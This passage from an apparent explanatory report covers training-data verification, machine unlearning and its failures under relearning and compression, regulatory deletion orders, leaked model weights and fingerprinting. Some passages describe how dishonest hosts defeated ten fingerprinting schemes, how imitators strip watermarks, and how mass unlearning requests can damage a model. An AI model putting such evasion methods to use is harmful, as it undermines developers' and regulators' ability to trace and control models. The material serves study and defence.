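where $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the two checkpoints, $D_i$ is the declared data and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The tolerance is needed because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow over many steps. If the developer added a large amount of undeclared data, the repeated segment should end somewhere else.

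A test that takes less computation relies on temporary overfitting. A model tends to predict a document unusually well immediately after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier can measure how well successive checkpoints predict a document that the developer claims to have used. If the prediction doesn't improve when the model supposedly trained on the document, the developer may have padded its list with data it never used. This test is of little use for finding data that the developer left off the list, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to try.

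Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from earlier research on proving that training took place. This is encouraging, but a developer with money at stake may invent new ones. Small additions are the obvious weakness. Suppose training has 1,000 segments, and the developer used forbidden data in 50 of them. If the verifier repeats $s$ segments chosen at random, and a fraction $f$ of all segments contains forbidden data, the chance of picking at least one bad segment is about

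$$1 - (1-f)^s$$

Repeating 60 segments gives about a 95 percent chance of detecting forbidden data. If the developer put all the forbidden data into one segment, the chance falls to 6 percent. Even if that segment is repeated, a few records among millions may change the weights by less than the tolerance.

Repeating 60 of 1,000 segments also takes 6 percent as much computing as the original training run. For a model such as DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, that is 168,000 chip-hours. To restart training from a checkpoint, the developer has to save extra numbers alongside the weights. Each checkpoint of the one-terabyte model might therefore take up 6 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take up 6 petabytes. The hospital group's fine-tuning might take a day on its 64 chips, so an auditor could repeat the whole run.

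Later work tried to remove the tolerance or hide the data from the verifier. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 how to control rounding so that different types of chip reach exactly the same result, but they tested this only on fairly small models. Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it trained correctly without revealing anything else. Kaizen, a 2024 system of this kind, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million learned numbers. The model in the hospital example has 50,000 times as many. For now, a verifier generally has to see the data and the checkpoints, or trust protected hardware to do the checking.

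Even a complete proof covers only one model, so it can't show that the developer never trained another on the same hospital's records. It also can't show that the developer had permission for the data on its list, or that no document on the list is a paraphrase of a forbidden one.

### Why membership tests give weak evidence

Without the developer's cooperation, an outsider can try a membership test, which checks whether a certain record was in the training data. The test usually measures how well the model predicts the record, on the theory that models better predict text they were trained on. For large models the difference is small, because they typically train on most documents only once or a few times among trillions of words. A routine discharge letter is also easy to predict even if it wasn't in the training data. When Duan and colleagues tried several such tests in 2024 on the Pythia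 models, whose training data is public, most barely beat random guessing.

Suppose a test flags 6 percent of the records a model trained on and 5 percent of those it didn't. If a record was equally likely to be in either group, a flag raises the probability that the model trained on it from 50 percent to only about 55 percent.

Testing many records helps in principle. Out of 10,000 patient letters, the test should flag about 600 if the developer used all of them and about 500 if it used none. Chance would usually move the 500 by only 20 or so. But this comparison depends on knowing the 5 percent false-alarm rate exactly, which requires similar letters that the model has certainly never seen. The model cannot have seen letters written after its training, but with those the test may pick up differences in dates, drug names or templates.

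An owner can get better evidence by preparing the data before sharing it. The hospital could generate a million random strings, choose one at random, and hide it in several documents. A model that wasn't trained on that string would have only a one-in-a-million chance of predicting it better than all the others. If a model does predict it best, this shows that the planted text reached the model, but not who put it there. Tests also tend to work better on fine-tuned models, because developers often fine-tune by training repeatedly on a small set of records.

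### The EU's training-content summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template, companies report the types of data and their approximate amounts, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed, scraped, user or synthetic data. They also describe how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

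A large company that scrapes data has to list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content it took from them. If it had crawled 20 million domains, it could leave out 18 million, probably including a small clinic's website. A domain name also doesn't identify which pages the company copied. For many private datasets, the company only has to give a general description.

Rights holders can use the summary to decide whom to question, and regulators can ask for more information. A custody record would list each dataset's hash, the permission that covered it, and the location of every known copy, but the summary doesn't have to include any of these. An outsider therefore has no hashes to recompute, and can't tell from the summary alone whether a company left out a dataset it had no right to use.

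## Withdrawing data from a model already trained on it

Suppose a patient of the hospital group withdraws her consent in February, after the group has fine-tuned the developer's model on the records of 200,000 patients. Deleting her record from the database does not remove its influence from the fine-tuned model's weights.

Some calculations are easy to undo. If the group had used the records only to work out its patients' average age, it could subtract her age from the total, divide by 199,999 and have exactly the average it would have had without her. Training is harder to undo because it is a long series of small corrections, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. In simplified form, one step is

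$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, g(W_t, x_t)$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $x_t$ for the records used in that step, $g$ for the direction in which the model's error on those records grows fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size. If the patient's record came up at step 500, it changed the weights that the program started from at step 501, and so it changed every later correction too. Subtracting the correction made at step 500 would leave those later effects in place.

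In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no efficient way to measure one record's effect on a neural network's weights. Training programs also process records in random order, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

### Retraining from scratch

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the withdrawn data. Bourtoule and colleagues judge every other method against retraining. They require that training with the data and then unlearning it produce each possible model with the same probability as training without it. The weights don't have to be identical, since they vary from run to run anyway.

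Retraining meets this standard but is expensive for a large model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training the developer's 500-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second per H100, that is about 31 million chip-hours, or four months on 10,000 chips, and would cost about $62 million at $2 per chip-hour. Some designs cost much less to train. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at the same price, largely because it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. But no developer will spend even that much every time somebody withdraws a document.

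The hospital group can remove a record much more easily because the developer's original model was never trained on its patient records. The group can go back to the original weights, fine-tune them again without the withdrawn record and delete the old version. If fine-tuning takes a day on 64 chips, each run uses 1,536 chip-hours, worth about $3,000, so handling requests in monthly batches would cost about $37,000 a year. The group would also have to find the old version's checkpoints, backups and derivatives, so it needs a copy inventory much like the developer's.

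### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting each record's influence to one model. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The system runs every model on each query and returns the most common answer. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

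The saving depends on how many shards the withdrawals affect. With $S$ equal shards, a random withdrawal misses any given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, and $K$ withdrawals all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)$$

With 20 shards and a batch of 20 withdrawals, this comes to 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13. The saving shrinks quickly as the batch grows:

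| Withdrawals in the batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Saving compared with full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 77% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 36% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 5% |

SISA also trains on each shard one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before adding each new slice. Retraining can then resume from the last copy that was not trained on the withdrawn record. On average, this makes handling a single withdrawal up to 1.5 times as fast.

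With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight withdrawals from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 withdrawals only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. Its top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. In a test with ten shards of another photograph collection, starting every model from one trained on public data kept the loss in top-five accuracy below one point.

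Splitting all of a large language model's training data this way looks impractical. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably be much weaker than one trained on all of it, and the developer would have to run all 20 for every answer. The hospital group could use SISA for fine-tuning, but with 20 withdrawals it would save less than nine hours of a one-day job.

The saving is larger if the developer can guess who will withdraw. If the hospital put the records of all patients whose consent expires this year into two shards, their 20 withdrawals would affect only those two. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping people this way, but warn that it could make the model's predictions less fair to groups whose members are more likely to withdraw.

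### Adjusting the weights directly

Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained weights directly, without the expense of training the model again. One widely tested method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer collects texts on the subject that the model should forget, along with ordinary texts on which its behaviour should stay the same. It then briefly trains a few of the model's layers to reduce

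$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the signal inside the model at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is the same signal in the original model, $x_f$ is a text to forget and $x_r$ is an ordinary text. The first term pushes the signal for the text to forget towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term penalises changes to the signal for ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

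RMU uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that retraining does, but its formula does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone from the weights. The weights may still contain it, even if the model can no longer retrieve it in the usual way.

Researchers can look for hidden knowledge by training the unlearned model a little more and measuring how much of that knowledge returns. Many measure this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, after unlearning with RMU, ELM and the paper's own method, K-FADE. After 200 training steps of eight examples each, nearly all of the model's performance on the biology questions returned. K-FADE resisted relearning best when the new training text came from Wikipedia, but it did not withstand training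 on related documents.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. After modest retraining, the model treated with the unlearning method RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions, and one treated with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained about 30. These gains are large, since guessing scores 25 percent on these four-option questions. Some other models regained little, but their general abilities had already collapsed. An auditor who checked only for recovery might have mistaken that damage for successful unlearning.

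*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for this fragility. Existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, so the paper's method mainly targets those patterns. In its tests on WMDP and another dataset, much less of the knowledge returned.

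### Compression can bring knowledge back

Compressing a model can restore some of the knowledge it had unlearned, without any further training. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values allowed for its group. Unlearning often moves a weight only slightly, so the old and new values may round to the same number. *FIT to Forget* (2026) gives an example in which unlearning had set a weight to 2.412567 and compression rounded it to 2.2858, which undid much of the change.

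Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that compressing a model can restore knowledge it was supposed to forget. They tested unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept about 21 percent of the knowledge targeted for removal, and 83 percent after 4-bit compression. A hospital that compressed its model to save memory could therefore bring back withdrawn data by accident.

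Newer methods do better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method, MASC, keeps word-for-word memorisation low after 4-bit compression. But the score for knowledge of the forgotten text rose from about 19 to 29 for a set of news articles, while it fell from about 31 to 25 for a set of books.

In *RepSelect* (2026), compression and further training on harmless text raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving the forgotten biology answers by at most 0.1 points. That is much better than the earlier results, but the paper's main fine-tuning attack, which used a different set of documents, was at least as strong a test as any of the others.

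A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers could also reapply K-FADE's weight change after each round of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that this lowered performance on the dangerous questions, even in models that had just been trained on the forgotten material. A customer with its own copy of the weights could skip this step.

Unlearning on request also gives attackers a way to damage a model. *FIT to Forget* warns that someone posing as an ordinary user could send a rapid stream of unlearning requests until the repeated changes ruin the model's general abilities. The developer should therefore check that each requester has the right to withdraw the data, and test the changed model before deploying it.

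### Keeping each owner's data in a module

Another approach is to keep an owner's data out of the shared weights from the start. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe a model made of a public part and removable modules, each trained on one owner's data. They began with a 7-billion-weight model trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. To contribute, an owner copies this model's feedforward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The owner trains the copy on their own data while the public model's own weights stay frozen. The owner then hands over the trained module but never the data.

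In the combined model, a router scores the modules for each token and sends the token to the four that score highest. Each module has its own row of numbers in the router. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator removes the module and its row. The rest of the model works without further training.

Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven modules, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts:

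| | Public model alone | With all seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |

Removing FlexOlmo's news module made the model worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. Keeping the data separate moderately lowers performance. In a smaller comparison with three modules, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5. But the jointly trained model used about twice as much computing power, and with equal computing power it averaged only 46.3.

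The shared parts learned nothing from the owner's private dataset, because they were frozen while the module was trained. They may still have learned the same text from public data. If a newspaper removed its module, for example, the shared parts could still have learned its articles from copies on other websites. Shi and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by removing news from the public training set.

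Tuning the router, an optional step after combining the modules, can also leave a trace of a module that the operator later removes. The operator tunes the router on public texts that resemble each owner's data. This adjusts all the rows together, so the remaining rows may still reflect competition with the removed module. The operator could go back to the untuned router, which averaged 51.3 compared with 52.4 for the tuned one, or retune the remaining rows without the texts chosen for the departed owner.

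While in use, a module can reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and let it try ten times to continue the text. The public model, which had never seen the documents, closely reproduced 0.1 percent of them. FlexOlmo with the mathematics module reproduced 0.7 percent, and a model trained directly on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6 percent. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much the module can reveal about any one record.

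The design works best for withdrawing a whole dataset, for example when a publisher's licence ends. If one patient withdraws, her hospital still has to retrain its module without her record or remove the module. Removing a module from the operator's model does not affect copies that other people have downloaded.

### Checking that a model has forgotten

An outsider can't tell what data a model was trained on from its weights alone. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training twice on the same data can produce different weights, and that a given set of weights could have come from more than one dataset. Evidence of what a model was trained on therefore has to come largely from the training process.

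If the developer retrained the model, an auditor can check the retraining by repeating random parts of it, as in the proofs of training data that Choi and colleagues describe. With SISA, the auditor needs to repeat only the retraining of the affected shards, provided there is already reliable evidence of which records were in which shard. Repeating an approximate unlearning adjustment shows that the developer carried it out, but not how much knowledge it removed.

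Questioning the model gives weaker evidence that the data has been removed. A developer could train the model to refuse questions about the withdrawn data, or filter its answers, without removing anything from the weights. The tests on RMU also show that a model can answer badly and then regain most of its knowledge after 200 training steps.

Retraining the model on the withdrawn data is a more demanding test, but the result can be hard to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability when a model with 3 billion weights had to forget a set of invented authors. In a separate test, the method's results got worse after one round of training on the forgotten texts. That decline alone doesn't show how much the model still remembered and how much it relearned from the texts.

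*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tests an unlearned model against a control trained only on the data that was supposed to remain. The auditor gives both models the same extra training. If the control needs 500 steps to reach a certain score and the unlearned model needs only 50, the unlearned model probably retained something. The final score is not enough, because either model will learn the material with enough training.

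The control model is retrained without the withdrawn data. Making one for the developer's one-terabyte model would cost the auditor about $62 million. The hospital group could make one in a day, but then it might as well use the control and delete the unlearned model.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) scored 150 unlearned models on 20 measures. After 4-bit compression, many models scored lower on measures of how closely their answers matched the original text. An auditor could mistake this drop for better forgetting when compression has only made the model worse at producing text. *Open-MMUnlearning* therefore also compares changes on the withdrawn data with changes on matched control questions.

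A model that passes every existing test may still fail a new one. The evidence is even weaker for a single patient's record, because membership tests are very unreliable. Testing the new model also doesn't show that the developer deleted the old one.

### What American regulators have ordered

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to delete models. One of the first, in 2021, was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. It had to delete the improperly obtained content and the models and algorithms it had developed from it.

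The order required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Lying in such a statement is a crime, which gives a company a good reason to comply, but a sworn statement isn't an independent inspection. Everalbum had also used its face-recognition technology in services for business customers. The order was directed at Everalbum, so it did little about anything those customers might already have built.

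In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over data collected from children without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023, the FTC went further in its settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, and instruct third parties to do the same. That instruction could work only if Rite Aid knew who had copies and those companies complied.

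A 2026 case shows that deletion can come long after data is shared. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) reports the FTC's allegations that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai and that Clarifai received the photos without paying or signing any agreement on their use. Without an agreement, OkCupid had no contractual end date or deletion duty to enforce.

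The FTC's proposed order barred OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. The article also reports that Clarifai deleted the models trained on them. Both claims are Clarifai's own, made 12 years after the photos were transferred. Anyone who had trained another model on the deleted models' outputs in the meantime would still have that model.

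### The European position

In Europe, data protection authorities can also order the deletion of a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU countries' authorities, explained its view in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. If a company unlawfully used personal data to develop a model, an authority can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate.

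Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant. If a model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Unlearning could therefore help a company keep a model that it would otherwise have to delete, but the authority would first have to decide whether the tests were convincing. A company that deploys someone else's model should also make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. The opinion therefore applies to derivatives to some extent, but it is general guidance, not an order to delete a particular model.

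European courts have disagreed on whether a model contains copies of its training data, which affects what copyright owners can ask a court to destroy. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings, and they concerned different models and different laws.

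### The Anthropic authors' settlement

The $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and publishers required the company to destroy files but left its models alone. The authors had sued over books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval* reports that a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but pirating them was not. The ruling gave the authors a much stronger claim over the files than over the models.

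The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, Anthropic must destroy the original files from both libraries and all copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. IBTimes UK reports that the court overruled objections from people who wanted it to order Anthropic to delete its models.

Anthropic has also stated that it didn't train any of its commercially released language models on any part of either collection. If that is right, there is no released model to withdraw the books from, but the statement doesn't cover models Anthropic kept for internal use. An outsider would need the training records of every released model to check the statement.

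Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books but kept claims about the models' outputs and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. An author whose book appears in a model's answer can still sue over that answer.

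Destroying every file may take some time. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, so Anthropic may have to keep some of the files as evidence. By early September 2026, law firms that wanted a share of the fees had also filed two appeals against the court's decision, and an author or rights holder who objected to the settlement's terms had filed a third.

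## What can be enforced after a copy escapes

A court could order Anthropic to destroy its pirated books because the court knew which company had them, but a developer that loses control of its model weights often doesn't know who has them. A thief may have taken the file from the developer's systems, or a licensed customer or researcher may have passed on a copy. Some developers give up control deliberately by publishing the weights. A rival can also copy much of what a model can do, without taking any file, by training its own model on that model's answers.

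### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. The leaker was probably an approved researcher or someone who knew one. Everyone who downloads a file over BitTorrent also sends pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single host it could ask to remove it.

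Users soon put copies of LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Vice reported that Meta seemed to be filing takedown requests to slow the spread. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub, Meta alleged that most copies of the reported repository infringed as much as the original did, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. GitHub doesn't accept ordinary files above 100 megabytes, so these repositories probably contained mainly download scripts and links rather than weights. The notices made LLaMA harder to find on popular sites but didn't affect the copies people already had. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

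In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a compressed 70-billion-weight model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people noticed that it answered much like the models of the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. He suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. Other users converted the file back into a format suitable for training and published fine-tuned and merged versions.

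Mistral apparently didn't think suppressing an old model was worth the effort, so the Miqu leak is weak evidence of what a determined company could have achieved. The LLaMA leak is better evidence, because Meta tried to stop the spread and failed.

### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose 1,000 people have a copy of a leaked model, and the developer asks all of them to delete it. If each of them does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that no copy remains is

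$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004 percent. On average ten copies are left, and any one of them can supply another thousand people.

| People with a copy | Average number of copies left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

For an even chance of removing all 1,000 copies, each holder would have to delete with a probability of about 99.93 percent.

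Real holders don't decide independently. If all 1,000 worked for one company, a single court order might make nearly all of them comply, and the chance of success would be far higher than in the table. But if even one holder is determined to keep the model, the chance is zero whatever the others do. A crowd of anonymous downloaders very likely includes such a person. The calculation also assumes the developer can contact everyone. A recall is therefore worth attempting mainly in the first hours of a leak, or when only a few known organisations ever had the file.

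### Licences, court orders and takedown notices

A developer can end a licence if the user breaches it. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and later models require a user whose licence Meta has terminated to delete the model. An ordinary company will probably comply, since it has assets to lose and employees who might report it, but an army might not. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) describes reports that China's People's Liberation Army had begun using a version of Llama for military purposes. Meta replied that this violated its terms, but it had no means of enforcing them. The original Reuters report relied on research papers by people at military institutes, so it is weak evidence that soldiers were using the model, but Meta could not have stopped them if they were.

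Other licences give the developer no right to terminate them. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for published weights, grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence. The developer can stop hosting the file, but people who have it can lawfully keep using it and give copies to others if they preserve the required notices.

If someone steals unpublished weights, the developer can sue for theft of trade secrets. An American injunction binds the defendants, their employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them, but not a stranger in another country who later downloads the file. Publication of the weights also weakens the developer's claim, because trade secret law only protects information that is kept secret.

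Takedown notices in the United States rely on copyright, which may not protect weights, since a training program computes them without a human choosing any of the numbers. Platforms usually remove the files anyway, because prompt removal protects them from liability. But an uploader who is willing to be identified can file a counter-notice, and the platform then normally restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues, which would test the unsettled copyright question in court.

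Platforms can also block new uploads of identical copies. Removal is useful even if altered copies get through, because most people look for models on a few well-known sites. If a leaked model isn't there, it spreads more slowly, which gives the developer more time to find the first people who got a copy.

Removing model weights achieves even less after a deliberate release. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that withdrawing published weights would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

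### Recognising a copy that someone has changed

A developer has to show that a leaked model is its own before it can enforce anything against a company that runs the model. File hashes won't help if the company has fine-tuned the weights. The developer then needs what researchers call a fingerprint or a watermark, a mark that survives such changes.

A common method uses secret questions. Before it hands the model to a customer, the developer chooses, say, ten odd questions with ten odd answers and briefly trains the model to give those answers. It also publishes a hash of the list, so that nobody can later accuse it of picking questions to suit the accused. When a suspicious service appears, the developer puts the ten questions to it as an ordinary user. If an unrelated model would give each secret answer with probability $q$, the chance of at least $k$ matches out of $n$ is

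$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

With ten questions and $q$ at one in a thousand, three or more matches would occur by chance about once in 8 million tests. Fine-tuning could therefore remove seven of the ten matches and still leave strong evidence. If each customer's copy has its own questions, the matches also point to the customer who leaked it. Mensch said the Miqu file was watermarked, but not whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer.

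These marks survive ordinary changes fairly well. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that secret questions generally survived fine-tuning in the 11 language models they tested. Cong and colleagues found that year that fingerprints of this kind also survived when a model was merged with others, while the watermarks they tested did not. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. The large number matters because each question can be revealed as evidence only once.

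Someone who is trying to remove the marks is much more likely to succeed. Later in 2025, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest company hosting the model could, and defeated all ten while keeping the model useful to customers. A host controls everything that reaches the user, so it can, for example, filter out answers that don't fit the question.

Detecting imitation requires a different kind of mark, because the imitator never has the weights. The developer can make its model slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule. A model trained on those answers picks up the same preference, which the developer can test for. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this preference could be detected with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text came from the watermarked model. But Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that imitators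 could eliminate it by paraphrasing the answers before training, or by cancelling the preference as the trained model generates text.

Sometimes a model has a fingerprint that nobody planned. In 2024, users accused a student project at Stanford, Llama3-V, of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from a Chinese team. The Chinese model could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips, which it had learned to do from data the team had never published. Llama3-V could read them too, and made the same mistakes. Its creators apologised and withdrew it. Evidence of copying was enough to make them act because they depended on their reputations, as most established companies do. The same evidence would have had less effect on an anonymous uploader.

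### Records of a model's ancestry

Every derivative is another model that a developer would have to find. A lineage record, which states which model each derivative came from, makes finding them possible. On Hugging Face, the uploader can name the base model in a field on the model's page. The Weight Custody Manifest also records derivatives, but only for software that follows the standard.

Both depend on whoever makes the derivative. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model with some government funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could have edited those files.

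An accurate lineage record can still fail to enforce the original licence. In 2023, the developers of Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Users had to obtain LLaMA separately and add the differences to its weights. This formally complied with Meta's licence, but the method worked equally well with a leaked copy of LLaMA.

Outsiders can reconstruct some missing records of which models were derived from others by comparing the models' outputs. Nikolić and colleagues did this in 2025 with more than 600 small models. When their test identified one model as a derivative of another, it was right 90 to 95 percent of the time, but it missed 10 to 20 percent of true derivatives. These results are accurate enough to decide which models to investigate, but a court would want more evidence.

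Knowing a model's ancestry also helps people who aren't in a dispute with its developer. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, companies using its derivatives need to know. Those companies also can't assume that the original safety training is intact. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance.

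### What computing power still limits

A person with a stolen copy still needs chips to run it. The one-terabyte model from the hospital example shrinks to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, running one copy costs $8 an hour. Almost anyone can afford that, and a single copy may be enough to write malicious software.

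Running the model at large scale is much harder. To keep 10,000 copies working at once, an attacker would need 40,000 chips, which would cost $80,000 an hour, or about $700 million a year. A cloud provider is likely to notice a customer of that size and could refuse to serve it. Export controls also limit access to chips, with the weaknesses already described. They do little against a state that has its own chips.

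Most individuals don't have the hardware to run the largest published models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of 18 of the same chips. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that laptops going on sale in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, can run models of roughly 120 billion weights. Holding Kimi K3 would take 11 laptops with that much memory.

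But small models keep catching up with large ones, partly because developers train them on the large models' answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights that it had trained on the outputs of R1, its 671-billion-weight reasoning model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated later that year that a model running on one gaming card could match the benchmark scores of the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do. But if the trend continues, limits on computing power will delay but not prevent widespread use of a leaked model's abilities.

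### Copying a model through its answers

Imitating a model can be cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 by collecting 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them. Two months later, Gudibande and colleagues cautioned that such imitations learned the original's style better than its knowledge. Human judges liked the answers, but the imitations closed little of the gap with the original on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

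The campaigns that developers described in 2026 were far larger. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that it believed was meant to copy Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes. All these claims come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't check the logs.

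Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might exceed in a month. A quota on each account would therefore have caught little, and the company needed to notice that the accounts were working together. If each exchange contains 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion a developer might use to train a large model. The imitator therefore still has to train a capable model of its own, which it then improves with the answers. Closing the accounts stops the collection, but the imitator keeps the answers it already has.

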